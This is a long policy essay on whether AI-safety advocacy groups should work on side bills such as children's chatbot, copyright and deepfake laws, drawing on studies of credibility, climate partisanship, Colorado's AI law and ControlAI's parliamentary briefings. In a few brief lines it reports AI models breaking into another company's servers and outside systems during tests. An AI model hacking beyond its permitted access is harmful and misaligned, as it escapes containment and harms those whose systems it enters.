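Helping with a chatbot bill uses a safety group's staff time and carries four other risks. Sceptics may take the group's warnings about extinction less seriously, or one party may decide that the group sides with the other. If the law proves unpopular, opponents can use it to argue against better ones, and allies can gradually change what the group asks for. Critics have described all four risks, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

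### The astronomer and zoning reform

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, starts with a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an Asteroid Deflection Institute, but she also tweets constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention left over for housing, and they will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

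The essayist accepts that AI safety has to take part in politics, since asking governments for treaties or limits on computing power is political. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the mission needs, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism, the Middle East or whether San Francisco should build more homes. Each of those opinions makes both the speaker and the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who don't already agree.

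The essayist offers no data on this, but researchers have tested a similar question about scientists. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, and the other half, the control group, read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short message. When offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

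The journal gained almost nothing from the endorsement. Biden supporters trusted it only slightly more, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate. Trump supporters also trusted American scientists in general a little less, so the essayist is right that others lose trust too, though the journal suffered most of the loss. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. A group with a reputation for neutrality may therefore lose the most trust by endorsing a candidate.

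Scientists also lose credibility through their own political posts. In *Politicized scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics with different political leanings. They found the politically neutral ones most credible, and stronger political posts reduced credibility more.

Advocacy on a scientist's own subject seems much safer. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* describes a 2014 experiment in which more than 1,200 Americans read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility did not noticeably fall when he called for action on climate change, or even for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. The experiment did not include openly partisan statements.

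A chatbot bill is closer to the climate scientist's coal policy than to an endorsement of Biden, so these results suggest that supporting one does little harm to a safety group's credibility. The essay's own rule is less clear. If load-bearing politics means the policies the movement was formed to pursue, such as licensing and treaties, then chatbot and copyright bills are both hobby politics. But the essay also defines it as whatever politics the movement must do to achieve its central aims, which could include a bill that is useful as a means. Unlike a parental-consent bill, the Safe AI for Kids Act arguably fits this second definition, because it would establish outside testing before release.

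Copyright is harder to judge. Making AI companies pay musicians for training data would do nothing directly to prevent extinction, but musicians' groups helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and supporting them on copyright might keep them as allies. If that is enough to make a bill relevant to existential risk, any cause with useful supporters qualifies, and a rule of working only on relevant bills no longer excludes much.

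The asteroid example suggests a more practical test, which is whether an outsider would find it strange for the same person or group to work on both issues. An outsider wouldn't be puzzled if the astronomer also testified about falling satellites. A group that warns about advanced AI and also wants companies to test chatbots passes fairly easily. Someone who expects extinction within ten years but spends a year working on royalties does look odd.

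One reader tested the essay's argument against two activists. Greta Thunberg seemed to him to have dropped climate change for other causes, which made him wonder what she believed. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, posts about dozens of subjects, but the reader had no doubt that Stallman considered climate change an existential threat, because he still posted about it almost daily. The essayist replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause by communicating badly. Two hand-picked examples are too few to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that dropping the main subject does more harm than adding others.

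### How climate change became partisan

The essayist's main warning comes from climate change. Campaigners had a universal message about the planet and everyone's children, but Americans still divided over it by party. The essayist blames three things. Companies threatened by carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades and billions labelling the issue left-wing. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international coordination, resembled what the left already wanted. And activists joined so many other causes that persuadable Republicans concluded they were being asked to accept all of them together.

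The history fits the first two claims fairly well. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned when climate change first attracted political attention about thirty years ago. Richard Nixon, a Republican, had created the Environmental Protection Agency and signed the Clean Air Act of 1970. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* (Swanson, 2026) describes a countermovement of conservative politicians and think tanks that began under Ronald Reagan. Its members first attacked environmental regulation directly. When the public kept supporting environmentalists, they turned to casting doubt on the science. By 2024, 93% of liberal Democrats wanted the president and Congress to give clean energy a high priority, compared with 26% of conservative Republicans.

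Other research emphasises what voters heard politicians say about the climate. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage between 1986 and 2014. Climate scepticism, including among Republican voters, rose and fell with messages in the news from leading politicians, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters moved away from a position because prominent Democrats held it, and their experiment with 3,000 Americans also supported this. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives' doubts about global warming came largely from what political leaders said. Their doubts about evolution, which politicians discuss much less, had no such connection to the news.

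*Up and Down With… Polarisation* (Fisher, 2025) distinguishes two explanations for political polarisation over climate change. In one, climate beliefs have become part of people's political identity, and the two sides have grown steadily more extreme. In the other, politicians use the issue strategically and sharpen the disagreement when events bring it to public attention. If the second explanation also applies to AI, an incident like the Hugging Face hack could make AI safety more partisan just when lawmakers are most interested in it.

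None of this research tested the essayist's third claim, that activists' other causes drove Republicans away. The closest evidence comes from experiments that combined climate policies with other measures. In one, described in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, 2,521 Americans judged climate policies alone or paired with a second measure. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *When it comes to climate action, beware the policy bundle* (2024), adding a social justice measure, such as race and gender quotas for contracts, lost support among conservatives and moderates and gained none among liberals. Adding a pause on new environmental regulations lost support among liberals and moderates without gaining any among conservatives. Adding infrastructure spending or economic redistribution made little difference.

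An earlier study was more encouraging. Parrish Bergquist and colleagues showed 2,476 Americans random packages drawn from 40 climate, social and economic policies. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made climate reform more popular, especially among people of colour, according to an abstract published by Auburn University. The measures that did harm in the later study were different, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But anyone who hopes to gain support for frontier AI rules by adding a second subject to the same bill should poll that combination first.

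A commenter objected that the essay's account of left and right was too simple. He pointed to Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters were almost evenly split on climate action, and suggested that AI was more likely to divide nationalists from internationalists. In a discussion of *A narrative history of environmentalism's partisanship*, a French reader said climate change is less partisan in France because the mainstream right there is roughly where Joe Biden is in America.

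These comments show that a right-wing electorate doesn't have to oppose climate policy, but advocates also need support from legislators. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a 2026 study of eight countries, found that the left and right disagree more among politicians than among citizens about whether people cause climate change. Right-leaning politicians were even less likely than right-leaning citizens to believe that they do.

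AI safety has not yet divided Americans in this way, though it could. Senator James Inhofe called global warming a hoax, and President Trump has said the same about AI taking over the world. If Tesler's result also holds for AI, conservatives who follow the news closely will be the first to adopt that view. The essayist wants advocates to cultivate champions in both parties, and working on children's chatbot bills is a good way to find Republican ones. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led on children's online safety, and the essayist names both as Republicans who are seriously worried about AI. Supporting a chatbot bill with a Republican sponsor might therefore make a safety group look less partisan, while supporting a discrimination bill with only Democratic sponsors would probably make it look more partisan.

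Another reader questioned the value of bipartisanship, arguing that safety-minded people should have joined the left, whose distrust of commercial motives might have kept them from going to work for AI companies. The essayist answered that much of the left considers AI a scam and so disagrees with the movement's basic premise, and that Republicans were in power. While Trump is president, a bill needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, whichever party controls Congress.

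### Colorado's discrimination law

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It would have required companies using these systems to assess their impact, run a risk-management programme and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Constangy explains in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law was peripheral to existential risk, even if unfair hiring software is a serious problem.

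Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with "reservations", and legislators tried and failed to amend it in both a regular and a special session in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. They postponed its start from February to June 2026.

Opponents of state AI laws then used Colorado's law as an example. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and allowed the government to withhold some federal funds (Holland & Knight, 2025). The order singled out Colorado, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently (Colorado Politics, *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*, 2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial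 Intelligence*, a briefing for state legislators, noted that the law had become part of the case for preemption.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block enforcement of Colorado's AI Act, calling the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. The Justice Department intervened and a federal court issued an injunction, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the law was due to take effect, Polis signed a bill to repeal and replace it (Byte Back (2026)). The new law starts in January 2027 and deals mainly with notice, record-keeping and human review. It drops the requirement that companies take care to prevent discrimination and doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination.

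Two years of work produced a law that never took effect and gave the president a convenient target. The law also lost the support of Governor Polis, who had signed it. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Polis had initially supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws and still favoured a national framework. Other states find it harder to defend their AI laws when a Democratic governor who signed one asks Congress to restrain the states.

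The damage to frontier AI bills seems to have been small, though. California enacted SB 53 when Colorado's difficulties were already well known, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks after Trump's order. Illinois and California have since passed further laws on frontier AI. The administration also attacked California's frontier AI law in a draft of the order that leaked in November 2025. Months before the order, Congress had come close to passing a moratorium, which technology companies strongly supported for their own reasons. Colorado's law probably made it a little easier to persuade Republicans to support preemption, but they would very likely have pursued it anyway.

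Trump's order attacked Colorado's law on discrimination but spared state laws on child safety, though both issues are peripheral to existential risk. Safety advocates who want to avoid this kind of backlash can learn more from that contrast than from general advice to stay away from side issues.

### When allies' demands take over

Anton Leicht worries about what happens to a movement's aims as it grows. He wrote *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in the late summer of 2025, when some advocates had begun trying to organise a mass constituency. He argued that most people who want AI regulated are worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies, not loss of control, so a popular movement would have to appeal to those concerns.

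In his view, such a movement would also struggle to stay focused on catastrophic risk. Members commit to specific demands and judge success by whether they win them, but useful demands on AI safety keep changing with the technology. He gave the example of a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling, so leaders would find it hard to justify changing their demands. Simpler, more popular demands would take over, and politicians could satisfy the movement with rules that did little about catastrophic risk.

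Leicht also warned that politicians, who treat protests as a sign of wider public feeling, would discount them if they learned that safety funders had organised them. Officials in the Trump administration were already watching where such groups got their money. Another danger, in Leicht's view, was that opponents would blame careful policy organisations for the worst behaviour of any protester.

His critics think the alternative is worse. One reader asked him to name a mass movement that had succeeded without broad public support. Transformer suggested that an attack on an AI chief executive may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn their fear and anger into political action.

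The one large test of capture so far went better than Leicht's argument would predict. In September 2026, children's and consumer groups signed a letter to Senate leaders that made demands about frontier AI and left out the groups' own issues. But the letter came after a summer of alarming incidents, when catastrophic risk was unusually prominent. It was also an agreement among professional organisations, whereas Leicht was writing about mass membership, which is harder to steer.

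Leicht opposes a broad movement, but he does not want safety advocates to ignore other issues. He recommends narrow organisations that each speak for one group or issue, such as workers on jobs or artists on copyright. His model is Encode, which combined a youth organisation with work on laws against sexual images of children. He thinks a group with a single concern is harder to capture, and that its mistakes do less harm to safety organisations because the public doesn't identify it with them.

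This partly supports the case for peripheral work but changes who should do it. The children's group would work on chatbots and the safety group on frontier AI, and each would help the other in particular fights. But if access comes from being useful on smaller bills, the children's group would gain most of that access. Encode avoided this problem by working on both subjects itself, so it is no longer the narrow kind of group Leicht had in mind.

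His plan also has a weakness that he identified in mass movements. If safety funders pay for an artists' group, opponents can call it a front, and that charge would probably be fairer than it would be against a protest. If the group is truly independent, it may accept a deal that protects artists and leaves frontier AI unregulated. The White House hoped child-safety groups would accept a similar deal in June 2026.

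### Whether one risk crowds out another

Many critics of AI safety assume that discussing extinction takes attention away from biased algorithms and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited between February and June 2024.

Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

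The headlines about extinction worked as intended, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
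| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger American sample. They had planned 69 hypotheses, so a few striking results were likely to appear by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant, whereas distraction would have produced a fall.

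These ratings came from people who had just read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they provide little evidence of how institutions distribute money, expertise and regulators' attention.

At the end of 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, checked whether present harms had lost out since interest in extinction jumped that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. Google searches for most of the critics and organisations he checked had risen or held steady.

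Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 related topics. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though more interest in existential risk went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. He admitted that his model probably left out other influences on people's searches. Three of the four roundtables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which he counted as evidence on the other side. Because foundations can take more than a few months to change their priorities, he could only rule out an immediate collapse in funding.

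Safety advocates considering a chatbot bill have the opposite worry, that work on present harms will crowd out concern about extinction. Neither study resolves this. The effect may differ by direction, because participants in the experiments already thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and concern about the less familiar danger may be easier to displace. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, so comparing its ratings of existential risk with the control group's could show whether this happens. Their paper focuses on how reading about existential risk affects concern about immediate harms, but their data are public.

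Congress's record in 2026 is rough evidence on whether side issues take time away from frontier AI. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills and no law on frontier AI, but none of the reports on the stalled Senate talks cited time spent on children's bills as a cause.

Even if work on side issues leaves voters as worried about extinction as before, it takes up an organisation's limited staff time. If a group with six policy staff assigns two of them to a chatbot bill for six months, it has used one person-year, a sixth of its policy capacity for that year. It can recover some of that capacity if the bill attracts new donors or if the two learn something useful for frontier AI.

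The Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, shows how much more a group can lose. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, the club gave up its single focus on climate change for a broader agenda, and the resulting internal conflict weakened it. It has lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it had in 2019, and has laid off staff three times since 2022 while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because many people had joined to oppose Trump during his first term. The club also changed its agenda far more than a safety group would by supporting one chatbot bill. But a group whose staff disagree strongly about copyright or discrimination could have a similar conflict even if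 it spent very little time on either issue.

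## The alternative of speaking to lawmakers directly about extinction

A safety group could ignore chatbot bills and spend all its time telling lawmakers that AI might kill everyone. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), does more or less this. Its supporters think candour persuades people. García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British parliamentarians she had briefed for ControlAI by May 2025 publicly backed a statement about extinction. People had warned the group that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

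Limited time is another reason to be direct. Gaining access through smaller bills takes years, and someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may not have that long. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raised the same problem with using the British abolitionists as a model, because they needed two decades to end the slave trade.

The case for raising extinction directly also depends on how much advocates are asking for. ControlAI wants countries to prohibit superintelligence and enforce the ban with inspections and sanctions. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that governments won't accept the burdens of such a ban unless they understand the danger. A senator who supports chatbot testing to protect children has no reason to accept sanctions against a country that builds a superintelligence. Goodwill from a children's bill might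 make lawmakers more willing to listen to an advocate, but the advocate would still have to make the argument about extinction.

Indirect advocacy can also look evasive. A legislator who learns that the people helping her with a bill on children and chatbots mainly fear extinction may wonder what else they haven't told her. According to Transformer, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in a survey that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the AI safety field's stated motives. He was criticising back-room deals, not chatbot bills, but the suspicion would be similar. A group can avoid it by being open about both concerns. It has less control over what lawmakers do after passing a chatbot law, when they may feel they have dealt with AI.

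### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI first campaigned on frontier AI. In late 2023 it opposed an international endorsement of AI companies' own safety policies, and then exemptions for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act. That December it turned to deepfakes, an issue peripheral to existential risk. It wanted the companies that make deepfake tools to be legally liable, as well as the people who use them.

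ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for Britain and the United States, and 64 British legislators who endorsed its policy. Most of the campaign's partners came from outside AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as a member of the wider coalition.

In December 2024, ControlAI started asking British parliamentarians for meetings about superintelligence. García Martínez found that at least 80% of those she met knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. She showed them a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let them read the signatures instead of asking them to take her word for it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One parliamentarian still thought that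 a company's board would stop any unacceptable project, since that was the board's job.

Miotti reported that by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices with fewer than 15 staff. By 5 May, 125 British legislators had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, whose authors disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. About three people did the British briefings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign went on to sign.

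The same authors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. That depends on whom one counts. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and about half of the other 93 are in the House of Lords. Dividing the authors' totals by each campaign's length gives these rates:

| Campaign | Length | Legislators per month | MPs per month |
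|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | about 66 months | 3.7 | 2.9 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. That is still impressive, since every MP already knew the subjects of the other two campaigns.

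The authors also state that ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, which is hard to reconcile with the 64 legislators who had endorsed its deepfake policy. At least one of them, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, backed both campaigns. Other contacts had left Parliament, because about half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new. Even if all 64 had signed again, they would be only about half of the 125. García Martínez attributed her meetings to cold e-mails, persistent reminders and introductions from people she had already met.

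The deepfake campaign probably helped in a different way, by giving ControlAI practice. ControlAI had already asked legislators to put their names and faces beside a short public statement, and it used the same method for superintelligence. A group could also have learned the method by campaigning on superintelligence from the start.

### What a signature is worth

The British statement describes the danger bluntly but makes a modest request. It attributes the extinction warning to scientists and company heads, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without breaking with the party. In the United States, ControlAI asks for a global prohibition of superintelligence, and its success rate in Britain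 may not carry over to that larger request.

Ted Lieu's record shows that a legislator who signs a statement on AI extinction risk may not support legislation soon afterward. He was the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed such a statement before ControlAI's campaign. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by frontier AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He said that being scared was not enough for legislation, and that he needed to know which harm a law would stop. In July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. His signature was thus a better guide to his position after three years than after one, though by then AI models had broken into another company's servers.

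ControlAI's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the group's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, compared with about 46 who had signed the statement. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, and such amendments rarely pass without ministers' support.

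Ministers hear about AI mostly from companies. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that they held at least 530 meetings on the subject with industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

There is also no control group to compare with the high rate of signing. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI may already be more worried than their colleagues, and some might have signed without a briefing. Political scientists controlled for this by randomly assigning lobbyists to state legislators, and found that the lobbyists' briefings had no measurable effect on support for bills.

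### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its first two decades on technical research. In early 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and communications. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Soares toured to promote it and spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

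The institute also has a detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. This answers part of Lieu's complaint, because a legislator who accepts the warning can see what the institute wants governments to do.

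In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices, Transformer reported. By September Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, according to LaCasse. The meeting may have influenced him, but he was already a leading critic of the AI industry, and the Hugging Face hack happened after the meeting and before the bill.

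### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress on catastrophic risk for two years before it ran out of money in 2025. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. Its staff met with congressional aides more than 400 times.

In a later account of the closure, a former employee said the centre had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders thought these mistakes explained most of the centre's trouble raising money. The former employee agreed that they mattered but also blamed donors for holding lobbying to too high a standard, and guessed that it received less than 3% of spending on AI safety. American tax law makes funding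 harder still, since donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby and many foundations can't give to them.

None of this shows that lawmakers rejected the centre's message. ControlAI was at least as blunt and was growing at the time, so frankness alone doesn't explain the closure. The centre also closed a year before the summer of 2026, when its licensing plan would have had a more interested audience. But its former employee conceded that nobody knows how much it achieved, so closing for lack of money doesn't prove that its approach was working either.

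The staff's view of what lobbying requires closely resembles the case for peripheral work. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A small group therefore has to earn attention by being persistent and reliable, and has to bring text that an office can use. The centre's clearest successes were changes to bills that three offices had already drafted, such as wider powers for a safety office. Although it was founded to speak frankly about catastrophe, the centre also found it useful to hold briefings on education and jobs and to write about AI's effects on music.

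### Why people rank extinction low but want regulation

According to Transformer, extinction came last among AI worries in every demographic in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. Seismic's published test of campaign messages is slightly less discouraging. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average score overall, but it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

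A British trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026 had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then said how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, human extinction scored 14. The essay argues that campaigners should lead with closer harms when they address the public, but accepts that ControlAI's approach worked on parliamentarians. The difference is plausible because a politician in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and look through a list of famous signatories, which someone reading a short message can't do.

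A worry can rank last and still be strong. Suppose a voter rates her concern about jobs at 9 out of 10, about children at 8 and about extinction at 7. Extinction comes last, but she may still want the government to prevent it. She could also support safety tests because of her other two concerns. In an earlier Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, three times as many people wanted more regulation of AI as were satisfied with the current amount (Seismic Foundation, *On the Razor's Edge*, 2025).

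Polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread alarm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though they worried more about people using AI to harm others. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll in which eight in ten wanted to keep AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which is less than ControlAI and the institute ask for.

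Concern doesn't necessarily change how people vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters just before the summer's incidents. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. That 6% may have risen since. If it is still low, a legislator can ignore the 86% who want safety standards without much fear of losing an election.

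Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that advocates should mobilise the public around jobs and children, because organised interests and officials largely decide policy on subjects that voters rank low. The same premise could support ControlAI's approach, since if a few legislators and officials will decide, advocates may do better to brief them than to wait for a mass movement. But companies have many more meetings with these legislators and officials than advocates do.

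### What changed in 2026

Much of the case for peripheral work assumed that advocates could not yet raise extinction with officials, as Nicolas Moës believed in Brussels in 2020. That assumption was already doubtful in Washington by 2023, when an advocate met with congressional staff 50 to 70 times in two months to discuss AI risks, as Orpheus and hath described in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

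In 2026 lawmakers began raising the danger themselves. On 16 April, three months before the Hugging Face disclosure, a House subcommittee's discussion of AI's potential turned to members' existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). In the autumn, Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about models "going rogue", LaCasse reported. Anthropic wants it to be possible to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Consumer and children's groups signed the September letter to Senate leaders, which warned about existential risk.

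Advocates therefore no longer need a chatbot bill as a pretext for a first conversation about catastrophe. ControlAI may have contributed to this change, since it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices before the summer. Researchers could check whether those offices supported bills like Lieu's sooner than others did. Until they do, the incidents and the warnings from company employees are the more likely cause.

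Speaking openly about extinction has not yet led to a federal law, and it may be dividing the public. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Legislators may soon respond differently to a plain warning about extinction depending on their party.

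## Choosing which debates to join

A safety group that policymakers already listen to about extinction may still benefit from working on other bills, but it can't work on all of them. To choose, it needs some idea of how much working on a smaller bill would help it later and what it would have to give up now.

### Assets for a later decision

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) divides the effect of research into two stages. Researchers first build up assets, which later help somebody with power, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, to make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions as well as an adviser's competence, credibility and contacts.

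Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than its written answers. For technical AI safety research, he put the share at more than half. These are guesses by someone who ran a research centre, and they are about research, not lobbying.

Most of the value of credibility and contacts comes from using them to influence a later decision. Suppose an analyst spends a year learning how states audit chatbots for child safety. That knowledge becomes much more valuable if Congress requires audits of frontier AI and a committee asks the analyst for help. Otherwise, the year's work has produced only whatever good it did for children.

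Dafoe's historical example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see, long before anyone could build one, that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have predicted, such as espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. An expert who could adapt to events, and whom the negotiators trusted, could have helped much more than an old plan. Dafoe predicted that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", though he thought people would learn a lot by trying to write one.

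The disagreement between this view and Klein's and Whittlestone's advice to have proposals ready is mostly about timing. Dafoe added that written answers become more important once a problem is clear and urgent. In late 2026, members of Congress were comparing drafts of frontier AI bills, so good text is probably worth more to a group, relative to contacts, than it was in 2020.

Dafoe's advice also depends on whether powerful AI arrives suddenly or gradually. He thought that if one developer suddenly builds a superintelligence, the priority is to influence the few groups most likely to do it. If AI changes society more gradually, as electricity did, existing institutions and knowledge of how they work matter more. He favoured preparing for both, but warned that this makes it harder to set priorities because many more subjects then deserve some attention.

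### Present harms as risk factors

Some issues look peripheral only because they affect existential risk indirectly. An existential risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example. Dafoe compared risk factors to smoking, since a policy that reduces smoking may do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy.

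*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) examines how the AI of its time could contribute to existential risk without AGI. Recommendation algorithms can spread false claims about vaccines, which would make a severe pandemic harder to stop. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. Rivalry over AI could lead countries to neglect safety or to fight a war with nuclear or biological weapons.

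In their diagram of these routes, tension between states affected five of the six sources of existential risk, while the change in governments' power over their own citizens affected only one. They considered this a reason to study tension between states first, but stressed that the conclusion was highly uncertain. An arrow shows only that a route exists, and one likely route can matter more than five unlikely ones.

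Parts of the diagram are also out of date. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought AI's effect on cybersecurity mattered for existential risk only through relations between states. Since then, AI models have broken into outside systems during tests. This suggests a more direct route, because a model that can hack may be harder to contain.

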